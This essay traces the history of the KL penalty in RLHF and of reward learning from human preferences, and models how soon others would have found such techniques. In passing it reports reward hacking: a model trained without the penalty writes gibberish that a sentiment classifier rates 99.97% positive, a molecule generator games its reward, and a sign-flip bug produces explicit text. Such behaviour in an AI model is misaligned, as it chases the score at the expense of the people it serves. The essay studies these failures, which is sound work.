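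The KL penalty is also hard to trace because it has had several names. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that earlier researchers called the approach "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. They use "KL-regularised RL" themselves. A historian who searched old papers for "KL penalty" could easily conclude that the idea is newer than it is. The letters refer to Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, the statisticians who defined the divergence in 1951, so they don't identify who first used it to restrain a learning system.

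### Tests for relabeling

Four checks help to separate real influence from a story that someone told afterwards.

- Did the alignment vocabulary come first, or does it turn up only in later commentary?
- Is there a chain? Start from the technique and go back one document at a time, following what each group says it took from whom.
- Is there a shared peculiarity? Look for a feature that the problem did not force on anyone, such as an odd constant, a mistake or an unusual choice of formula.
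- Does another route already explain everything? If a documented ancestor accounts for every part of the technique, the proposed one has nothing left to explain.

The OpenAI paper contains a good example of a peculiarity. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty weight β could end at quite different divergences from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β as training went on, to reach a chosen target:

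$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" raises β, the weight on its KL penalty, when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. It limits the relative error to 0.2 in either direction and multiplies it by 0.1, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Anyone might think of adjusting β, but nothing in the problem requires those two numbers. A later program that uses both almost certainly got them from this paper, directly or through somebody else's code.

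A documented chain from one idea to the other can establish influence on its own, and a very unusual feature shared by both is nearly enough. If another route fully explains the later idea, anyone claiming influence needs separate evidence. The claim could still be true, because people can draw on two sources at once.

### From control theory to melodies

The documented history of the KL penalty begins in optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system. Jaques and colleagues describe a branch called KL control, which studies an agent that maximizes its task reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. They cite a 2007 paper by Emanuel Todorov and two from 2012, one by Hilbert Kappen and colleagues and one by Konrad Rawlik and colleagues. Todorov's title, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, suggests one attraction of the approach,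 which is that measuring deviation by KL divergence can turn a hard problem about sequences of decisions into a linear one. This motive is mathematical convenience and doesn't depend on distrusting the reward. Todorov's paper came eight years before Taylor's work, so if being early were enough to earn the credit, control theorists would have a stronger claim than Taylor.

Jaques and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and several universities, had a different problem. They had trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and about 63% of the notes belonged to some excessively repeated stretch. The team wrote a reward from rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often, and used reinforcement learning to improve the network. They also kept a frozen copy of the original, and charged the new network for departing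 from it. Their objective was

$$L(q)=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\tau$ is a whole melody, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, $p$ is the frozen network's distribution over melodies and $q$ is the new network's. A larger $c$ keeps the new network closer to the old one.

The team tried three learning algorithms, two derived from KL control and a simpler one that added the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. All three nearly eliminated the repeated notes, and listeners rated melodies from all three significantly higher than the original network's. The team also trained a version on the music rules alone, with nothing to hold it near the original, and it lost what the original had learned from real songs. The frozen network gave that version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 possible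 actions.

Jaques and colleagues, like alignment researchers, used the formula because they distrusted the reward. They write that "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted", and support this with research on automatic scores for image captions and for dialogue. They also call their own music rules an incomplete measure of success. Their distrust weakens one possible argument for Taylor's influence, that control theorists supplied only the formula and alignment research supplied the reason for using it.

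In a second experiment, the team trained a network to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, rewarding properties such as being easy to synthesize. The network exploited the reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically high on one of the measures. The team patched the reward with extra penalties. Alignment researchers discuss failures like this as examples of a mis-specified goal, and this one came up in chemistry without their involvement.

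The music paper also made its own contribution. According to Jaques and colleagues, the original version of Ψ-learning used the policy from the previous round of training as its prior, and G-learning used a prior that treated all actions alike. They instead used a network already trained on data as their prior, and they report being the first to apply these methods to improve such a network. Language-model developers needed this step because their starting model holds nearly everything the system knows.

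### The KL term in OpenAI's 2019 paper

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the melody network with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the music rules with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They then trained the language model on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\rho$ the original model and $\pi$ the one in training. This expression, averaged over the replies that $\pi$ produces, is the KL-penalized objective. Multiplying the music paper's objective by $c$ gives the same expression, with $c$ in place of β. The music experiments used a coefficient of 0.5 and OpenAI's summarization experiments used 0.1 and 0.03, but these can't be compared because the rewards were on different scales.

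Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI adopted the music team's objective but not its algorithms. The music team's methods estimate how valuable each possible next note is. The OpenAI team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

They give three purposes for the penalty. Splitting the logarithm makes two of them easier to see:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\rho(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

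The last term rewards replies to which the model in training assigns low probability, which pushes it to spread probability over many replies. Ziegler and colleagues call this an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues had already pointed out the same effect and valued it because it kept their melodies varied.

The other term on the right rewards replies to which the original model assigns high probability. In OpenAI's style experiments, producing such replies was part of the task. The people who compared replies judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Similarly, the music team mainly wanted to impose rules without losing what the network had learned from real songs.

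The remaining purpose is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. This is the closest to Taylor's concern, and it has no exact match in the music paper, because hand-written rules have no training examples and so can't become unreliable outside their range. But Ziegler and colleagues discuss the same problem as "distributional shift", an ordinary machine-learning term for when a model is given inputs unlike its training data. They also addressed it by continuing to collect human judgements on the policy's latest output and retraining the reward model.

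To show what the penalty did, the researchers removed it and trained a model to score highly on a sentiment classifier, a program that estimates how positive a text is. The model's continuations began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated this text 99.97% positive. The researchers then tried an entropy bonus without the rest of the penalty. The output was more varied but still gibberish, so the bonus alone can't account for the penalty's benefits.

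An accident showed that the penalty for straying from natural language kept the text fluent but gave no protection against a goal opposite to the intended one. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense. The same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to get the worst possible ratings while still writing natural language. The instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

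### Searching the reference lists

Neither the 2017 music paper nor the 2019 OpenAI paper has Taylor's work in its reference list, and neither paper mentions quantilizers.

But the OpenAI list also omits Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. Their work did influence the OpenAI paper, through Jaques and colleagues, who cite all three. The control theorists dropped out of the references after only two years and one intermediate paper. This is a small case of obliteration by incorporation, and it involved no bad faith, because researchers normally cite the paper they took a method from, not that paper's sources.

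Taylor's absence from the list can't prove that she had no influence. But a reader can get from OpenAI's penalty back to Todorov in two citations, while no similar chain of citations leads to Taylor.

The other checks give the same result. Ziegler and colleagues discuss safety but use none of the vocabulary of quantilization. Their formula has the peculiarities of KL control, including the built-in entropy bonus, but not the quantilizer's top fraction or its cap. The control-theory route also accounts for the whole penalty except the argument about the reward model's valid range, which follows from knowing how learned models fail.

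On this evidence, saying that the KL penalty came from quantilizers would be relabeling it. The weaker claim that safety discussions influenced the choice of an existing method is harder to rule out. Several of the people at OpenAI were working on safety, and years of discussion about the danger of optimizing an imperfect goal may have made them quicker to choose a cautious method. An email or internal memo from 2018 or 2019 could support this claim, as could the recollections of one of the paper's eight authors. Without such evidence, it is only a reasonable guess.

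### A similar penalty between successive policies

Reinforcement learning has another KL limit that is easy to confuse with this one. Trust-region methods, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced under that name in 2015, limit the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. This is meant to keep learning stable, because a policy that changes too much in one step may get worse and then have trouble recovering. Jaques and colleagues group the original Ψ-learning with these methods, because its prior changes with the policy, and contrast it with their own fixed prior.

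Limiting the size of each update can allow a large total change that a penalty for distance from the original model would discourage. Suppose the original model gives an ordinary reply 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the odd reply by about 1.1 (exactly $e^{0.1}$). No single update moves the policy by more than about 0.0013 nats, so even a strict limit on each step would permit all of them. After 50 updates, the policy gives the odd reply 94% of the time, and its divergence from the original model is about 1.96 nats, roughly 1,500 times the largest single step. A penalty against the fixed original would have applied to that full divergence.

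The OpenAI work used both kinds of restraint. PPO, a successor to the trust-region methods, discourages large changes in any one update, while the KL term kept the policy near GPT-2. A historian who treated them as one idea might trace the KL penalty to Schulman's work, since Ziegler and colleagues cite PPO in the same part of their paper. That would be the same kind of mistake as tracing it to Taylor, because it relies on a resemblance even though Ziegler and colleagues name a different source for the penalty.

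### When a reinterpretation adds content

Describing an old technique in new terms can do more than relabel it. Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty makes most sense as Bayesian inference, the procedure for updating a probability distribution on new evidence. The original language model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the KL optimum, $P^*(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, is the updated distribution. Training a model toward this target is then variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is hard to compute exactly.

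Korbak and colleagues wrote this three years after the OpenAI paper and made no claim about where the penalty came from. They credit Jaques and colleagues with using the objective earlier, and they attribute the perspective to a framework called control as inference. They also remark that, although RLHF is popular, the reason for its KL penalty "is not widely understood".

A fair test of such a reinterpretation is whether someone who accepts it can predict, build or distinguish something that the old description didn't make clear. The Bayesian account passes this test in at least two ways.

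Without a KL penalty, the best policy for a given reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. On their account, the penalty is therefore useful even when nothing is wrong with the reward. Taylor's quantilizer limits a similar quantity, but it was designed for cases where the reward may be wrong.

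The Bayesian account also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never curses and otherwise talks as before. If the original model gives two acceptable replies probabilities of 50% and 40%, and a reply with a curse 10%, the target removes the curse and rescales the rest to about 56% and 44%, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 4. The developer can train a model toward this target, or leave the model alone and discard any reply that contains a curse. In the Bayesian account, both methods approximate the same distribution, though they look unrelated when training is described as reward maximization. The developer can therefore ask separately whether the target was wrong and whether the approximation was poor.

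A quantilizer fits the same scheme, since it conditions a trusted distribution on the action being in the top fraction. This mathematical relation is not evidence that one idea led to another, though a later reader might mistake it for that.

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right description. They observe that reinforcement learning without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while some methods work well by minimizing a divergence even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence explains the success, and that calling the method reinforcement learning "is just a redescription". Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the target distribution contains the reward. A method that tries to match that distribution still depends on the reward, even if it doesn't maximize the reward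 in the usual way.

Readers of a blog version of the paper accepted the same equation but disagreed about what the penalty is for, which mathematics can't settle. One argued that developers should usually want the single best output, and should put variety in the reward if they want it. On that view, staying close to the original model is a hack that keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying near existing text would then be an important protection.

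Proponents of the Bayesian view acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. They also acknowledge that it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that a popular version of the broader programme, which treats reinforcement learning as inference, performs poorly even on very basic problems because it doesn't properly account for what an agent would learn by exploring. A small modification corrects this. The flaw matters less for a model that writes one reply and stops than for one that searches the web or holds a long conversation. The criticism is also a sign that the inference view has content, because a pure change of vocabulary could not have failed in this way.

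### The KL penalty in 2025 and 2026

The penalty remains standard for training on human preferences, but some training for reasoning now omits it. Training for reasoning gives a model mathematics or programming problems and rewards it when a program confirms the answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, includes a KL term against a reference model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that term in *DAPO*. They reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't needed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also dropped it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a critique of GRPO. They argued that a reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, while a rule that checks answers has no such limit.

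Yu and colleagues reverse OpenAI's 2019 argument about the reward model's valid range. If the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy within that range, developers without a reward model don't need it for that purpose. Distribution collapse would still be a danger, and Yu and colleagues found that their models' output became less varied during training. They responded by loosening one side of the limit on each update, which DAPO inherits from PPO. DAPO therefore still limits how far the policy moves in each update, although it drops the penalty for moving away from the original model. In 2022, a commenter on the Bayesian paper had already written that well-tuned PPO could do without the KL penalty as long as developers optimized the policy only a little.

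These changes also affect how much credit there is to assign. The chain from Todorov through Jaques and colleagues explains where the KL penalty came from, but it deserves little credit for the final stage of training in a reasoning model trained without the penalty. Even for RLHF, how much credit the chain deserves depends on how soon someone else would have thought of keeping a language model close to its starting point.

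## Estimating when others would have found the technique

Anyone who claims that others would have found a technique anyway should estimate how much later they would have found it, because the delay could be a few months or thirty years. The estimate will be a guess, but stating the assumptions behind it lets other people correct them.

### Rivals who arrive at a constant rate

The simplest model treats rediscovery as a random event that is equally likely in every month. Let λ be the average number of rivals per year who would have reached the idea if the actual discoverers had done nothing. Divide $t$ years into $n$ short intervals. The chance that nobody arrives in one interval is about $1-\lambda t/n$, so the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the intervals shrink. If $T$ is the wait for the first rival, then

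$$\Pr(T>t)=e^{-\lambda t},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The expected wait until someone else finds the technique is also the expected speed-up. With λ = 0.5, it is two years, with a 37% chance that nobody else finds the technique within two years and an 8% chance that nobody does within five.

A rate of 0.5 per year could describe one laboratory that would have needed two years on average, or three that would each have needed six, because the rates of independent groups add. But the model should count only rivals whose version other people would have adopted. Merton pointed out that published findings have often gone unnoticed until someone else rediscovered them. If half the rivals would have gone unnoticed, the effective rate is 0.25 per year and the expected wait is four years.

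A contribution with several parts takes longer to replace. Merton argued that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many lesser scientists to do it. Suppose a paper contains three separate ideas, and rivals reach each one at a rate of 0.5 per year. The combined rate is 1.5, so on average rivals find the first idea after 0.67 years, the second after another year, and the third after another two. The field waits an average of 3.67 years for all three ideas, compared with two years for any single one.

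### The chance that nobody would have tried

The constant-rate model assumes that somebody would have arrived eventually. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody would ever have tried. The expected wait is then infinite, so the estimate needs a horizon $H$, a number of years after which it stops counting. If $p$ is the chance of "never", the expected speed-up within the horizon is

$$S=pH+(1-p)\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda H}}{\lambda}.$$

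With $p=0.3$, $H=10$ and λ = 0.5, this is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1.99, or about 4.4 years. The 30% chance of "never" contributes 3.0 of those years, more than two thirds of the total. Even if that chance were one in six, it would contribute half of the total.

The table shows how the result depends on the two guesses, with a horizon of ten years throughout.

| Rate λ per year | Expected wait if someone would have tried | Chance of no rival in two years, if someone would have tried | Speed-up if "never" has no chance | Speed-up with a 10% chance of "never" | Speed-up with a 30% chance of "never" |
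|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 2% | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 37% | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 82% | 6.3 years | 6.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.025 | 40 years | 95% | 8.8 years | 9.0 years | 9.2 years |

Quadrupling the rate from 0.5 to 2 shortens the 4.4-year estimate by only one year, while reducing the chance of "never" from 30% to 10% shortens it by 1.6 years. Two people who disagree about whether rivals were six months or two years behind may therefore be arguing about the less important number. Extending the horizon to twenty years raises the estimate from 4.4 to 7.4 years.

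The possibility that others would never have found the technique is an extreme case of uncertainty about the rate, and milder uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 per year. The expected waits are then one year and ten years, and an estimator should average these to get 5.5 years. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.55 per year, which implies a wait of only 1.8 years.

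It also matters what people would have used instead. Researchers curious about how jellyfish produce light discovered green fluorescent protein, which biologists now attach to other proteins to see them under a microscope. Few people studied jellyfish, so perhaps nobody else was close to discovering the protein, but several laboratories later tried it as a marker at about the same time. Without it, biologists might have used their next-best marker, and the loss would then have been only how much worse that marker was.

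### How often scientists duplicate each other

One possible source for the model's numbers is the record of duplicated discoveries in other sciences. Ogburn and Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton had assembled 264 by 1961. Clancy objects in a research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, that such lists prove only that duplication is possible. They leave out discoveries that nobody duplicated, so they can't be used to calculate how often duplication happens. For AI methods, they show that an important idea can easily have several discoverers, but not how likely that is or how long the later ones take.

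*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's bolder hypothesis, from 1961, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. Two years later, Merton added that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed to solve it. Merton warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" down to one or two grants per problem could make a discovery far from inevitable. So λ depends on how many people have the time and money to look for an idea, and isn't a fixed property of the idea itself.

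The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to infer more from the lists with Poisson models. A Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of events when the events are independent and their average number is fixed. If potential discoveries have μ discoverers on average, the number that scientists make three times should be μ/3 times the number they make twice. Suppose a list has 150 discoveries made twice and 50 made three times. Then μ is 1, and the model implies that scientists made 300 other discoveries only once and missed another 300.

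Estimating the chance that others would never have found a technique requires knowing how many discoveries nobody makes, and lists of multiple discoveries can't show that. In 1986 Simonton ran six simulations based on the same chance mechanism, with added complications such as scientists hearing about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of double, triple and higher multiples, but they produced different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. A good fit to the known multiples is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would have found a particular AI method.

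Surveys can provide the missing denominator. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports a 1966 survey in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether another scientist had ever published one of their discoveries first. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 16% more than once. These figures cover whole careers. Only 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through those projects, the risk per project was about 2.5%. At that risk, a scientist who completes forty projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once, so the two results are compatible. The survey measures how often this happens to ordinary projects, so its results may not apply to an AI technique that most laboratories now use.

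Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, made a more direct count in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and it stays confidential until its release, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload structures of the same or a very similar protein before either is public, neither can have copied the other's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their data, or about 5%.

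When a rival has already finished the same work, we can estimate the delay from the dates, without an arrival rate. For example, competing teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University worked on the same protein complex. Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, and Leiden uploaded its own a week later. The database released Irvine's on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. The Leiden team wrote that the position and orientation of the two proteins in Irvine's structure were essentially identical to theirs. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have had the structure about nine weeks later.

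The 5% figure leaves out teams that gave up before uploading anything, so it understates how many were working on the same problem. It also comes from a field whose questions have one right answer. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several papers can study the effect of a minimum wage with such different methods that the first does not scoop the others. AI methods are usually closer to the economics case. For example, two teams that want to keep a policy near a reference policy may choose different divergences. A loose description of the technique counts both teams and so gives a higher λ than a strict one. An estimate of λ is therefore meaningless without the description used to make it.

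Other counts vary widely for the same reason. Clancy describes a study of evolutionary medicine in which 197 of 3,488 new technical terms, or 5.6%, entered the field through more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers may have shared an author. The United States patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who invented something first between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy calculates is about 0.02% of successful applications.

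Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication. The average guess was 27%, but the rate in their data was 3%. Historians should therefore be cautious when researchers recall that a rival was about to overtake them, because the researchers may be remembering how worried they were.

### Important ideas attract more rivals

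Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would have happened if a paper had never been published. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing a typical paper's idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, that chance drops to 12%.

The higher rate is more plausible for important work. Hill and Stein found that papers on raced structures received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. *Competition in Science* reports that often-cited scientists are more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival. A base rate for average papers is therefore too low for a technique that became standard.

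A technique's later success doesn't show how many people were looking for it, because researchers choose problems that look important at the time. Clancy concludes that the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect. An alignment formalism written before anyone had a system to try it on could easily be one of these. A remedy for the gibberish that language models produce when trained on a learned reward is unlikely to be, because developers who train them this way will see the problem for themselves.

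Rivals can also change each other's speed. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins. The losing team might have taken longer without its competitor, so the gap between two finishers can understate the delay.

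### Publication stops rivals from finishing

Once rivals have read about a discovery, they have no reason to keep working towards it. So the fact that nobody else made it in the following ten years doesn't show that it was far ahead of its time, though people often argue that it does.

Hill and Stein could observe part of this process. Some teams had run their experiments but not yet uploaded a structure when a competitor's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from experiment to upload than teams that lost after uploading. They tended to add structures and write more about what the protein does, and they more often built on the winner's result. Someone who read only their finished papers could easily mistake them for follow-up work. Structural biologists are unusually secretive, and 80% of those surveyed rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. Machine-learning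 researchers commonly post papers before peer review, so they can learn of a competing method while their own project is still easy to drop.

The arrival model shows how much this matters. Start with λ = 0.5 and a 30% chance of "never", and suppose that the idea stays secret for $t$ years and no rival appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

$$\Pr(\text{never}\mid\text{no rival in }t\text{ years})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,e^{-0.5t}}.$$

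After two years without a rival, the chance of "never" rises from 30% to 54%, and after five years it reaches 84%. But if everyone capable of finding the idea read about it on the first day, no rival would appear whether or not "never" was true, so its chance would stay at 30% however many years passed.

The best evidence about long delays therefore comes from communities that could not easily read each other's work. Clancy reviews two cases. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations going to the opposing side's papers fell 85% from its pre-war level, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it,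 while Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases suggest that a discoverable idea can remain undiscovered for decades, but they don't show that this is common for major ideas, which may have crossed the border or had discoverers on both sides.

Carey reports a much smaller case, in which Mishra and colleagues independently rediscovered Taylor's algorithm. They evidently hadn't learned of Taylor's paper, so its publication didn't prevent the rediscovery. The two-year gap between the papers gives an estimate of λ = 0.5 per year, but a single gap is very weak evidence. Under the constant-rate model, a 95% confidence interval for the expected wait runs from about six months to 79 years.

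### Wentworth's question and the Mendel objection

Most collections of examples contain discoveries that several people made independently. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked LessWrong readers for discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. A good list of these would help correct the bias in those collections.

Even famous cases are hard to classify. Wentworth tentatively proposed special relativity, on the grounds that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics but only Einstein understood what it meant. A reply quoted Einstein's opinion that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". Wentworth considered how long others had failed to find the interpretation, while Einstein considered how much of the groundwork they had completed. Both are relevant, but they suggest very different rates of discovery.

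A commenter objected more generally that it is hard to verify that a discovery had only one possible discoverer unless the field neglected it for a long time, as biologists neglected Mendel's laws of heredity. Other people could have found the laws during those years, so their failure to do so is informative. But because of that neglect, Mendel's work changed little before others rediscovered it. A discovery that people read at once can change a great deal, but then we can no longer observe how long they would have taken to find it themselves. The discoveries that are easiest to verify as singular therefore often have the least counterfactual impact.

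Mendel's case also shows the limits of assuming a constant rate. He published in 1866, and several botanists reached his laws in 1900, so the rate was apparently close to zero for more than thirty years and then became very high. His discovery would have looked like a singleton to someone judging it in 1890 and inevitable to someone who looked only at 1900.

The commenter suggested some evidence that could still establish a singleton. If everyone in a small research community said that none of them had been close, that would be some evidence, although they might say so out of politeness and couldn't speak for their students. A lost proof that mathematicians hailed as a major advance when it was found forty years later would be more convincing. A long-stalled field that began to advance after a donor spent a billion dollars on it might be too, unless the donor had chosen it because results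 were already on the way.

Seeing every discovery as inevitable is the opposite mistake, and it is just as easy to make. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns that hindsight makes chance discoveries look destined, and that no one knows how many other routes could have led to the same discovery. People who know how a technique works tend to find it obvious, so they should be suspicious when the only argument is that someone would have thought of it.

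### Signs that a rival was close

An estimate should begin with what other people had and were doing just before the discovery became public. Four kinds of evidence can help.

- **Concurrent papers.** Look for work that other people finished before they could have read the discovery. Compare dates and content instead of relying on citations, because Hill and Stein found that fewer than 14% of losing papers cited the winner when the two came out within a month of each other. Also check how the rival came to the problem. The mathematician David Hilbert raced Einstein to the final equations of general relativity in 1915, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had already published. His near-success says little about what would have happened without Einstein.
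- **Available inputs.** List the mathematics, data, computing power and earlier systems that the technique needs. If the last of these arrived shortly before the discovery, rivals were probably not far behind. If everything had been available for years, the rate was probably low. A paper written four years before the last input existed also can't have brought the technique's use forward by those four years.
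- **Commercial motive.** Ask who would have made or saved money by solving the problem. A fault that customers can see attracts developers quickly and makes "never" unlikely. A harm that nobody has observed yet gives companies much less reason to work on it.
- **Rivals' unfinished work.** Drafts, code, grant proposals and abandoned projects are the most valuable evidence, because they show what people were doing before publication stopped them. They are also the hardest to find. Machine learning has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, although the histories of code repositories and dated conference submissions can fill part of the gap.

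These signs suggest a short delay for the KL penalty. Control theorists had published the mathematics by 2007, and developers could see the incoherent text that the penalty prevents. If λ is 1 and the chance of "never" is 5%, the expected speed-up over ten years is a little under a year and a half. Both inputs are guesses, but anyone who estimates five years has to explain why developers would have tolerated incoherent text for that long.

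Others would probably have taken longer to find Taylor's optimality theorem. Its mathematics is elementary and had been available for decades, no product depended on it, and Mishra and colleagues did not find it when they rediscovered the algorithm. With λ = 0.1 and a 30% chance of "never", the speed-up is 7.4 years. The KL penalty doesn't use the theorem, so those years don't add to the credit for RLHF. The case for RLHF depends much more on learning rewards from human preferences, where the record of earlier and concurrent work is fuller.

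## Preference-based reward learning: predecessors, concurrent work and the dispute over its impact

No document connects Taylor's quantilizer to the KL penalty, but the history of RLHF's other main component, a reward learned from human preferences, is much clearer. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI applied it to deep learning in 2017 and to language models in 2019, and OpenAI then turned it into a product. Alignment research almost certainly influenced RLHF. People disagree about how much it added to earlier work and how long others would have taken to do the same.

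### Learning from human judgement before 2017

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function. This is difficult when people can recognize success but can't define it, as with a robot that scrambles eggs.

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a system that learns to predict how people will score an agent's actions. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in early 2017, instead treats each piece of feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy and adjusts the policy directly, without such a predictor. This makes sense if a trainer praises a clumsy first attempt but criticizes the same performance later.

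Other researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores, an approach called preference-based reinforcement learning. By 2013 there was enough of this work for Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz to present a preliminary survey at a workshop on learning from feedback other than numerical rewards. Wirth and colleagues published a fuller survey in 2017.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) sorts the earlier methods by what the computer learns from the comparisons. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly, while Fürnkranz and colleagues learned a preference model, which predicts which of two options a person would choose without scoring either. Riad Akrour and colleagues in 2014, and Wirth and colleagues in 2016, learned a reward function, as RLHF does. A reward function scores every behaviour, so any standard reinforcement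 learning algorithm can optimize it.

### What the 2017 paper took over and what it added

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lists ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011. It also identifies the earlier work that each part of its method draws on.

| Part of the method | Earlier source | What changed in 2017 |
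|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward from comparisons, then optimize it | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | A neural network replaced a weighted sum of hand-coded features |
| Ask people to compare short stretches of behaviour | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Real people answered, where Wilson had simulated the answers |
| Turn comparisons into scores | The Bradley-Terry model, 1952 | The score is the total predicted reward over a video clip |
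| Ask about the most uncertain cases | Christian Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Disagreement among several networks measures the uncertainty |
| Improve the policy | Standard algorithms from 2015 and 2016 | Almost nothing |

Akrour's experiments involved small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games with no hand-coded features. They describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, and don't claim to have invented the approach.

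Their system does three things at once. The agent acts and improves its policy using the predicted reward. The program sends pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, to a person who picks the better one. The reward model then learns from all the answers so far. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

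The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If clip 1's score is 2 points higher than clip 2's, the model assigns an 88% probability to the person preferring clip 1. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks clip 1 and 2.13 if they pick clip 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of clips that people like. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

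People sometimes press the wrong button, however large the difference between two clips, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. The predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip therefore never exceeds 95%. A single mistaken answer adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, which limits how much it can distort the reward model.

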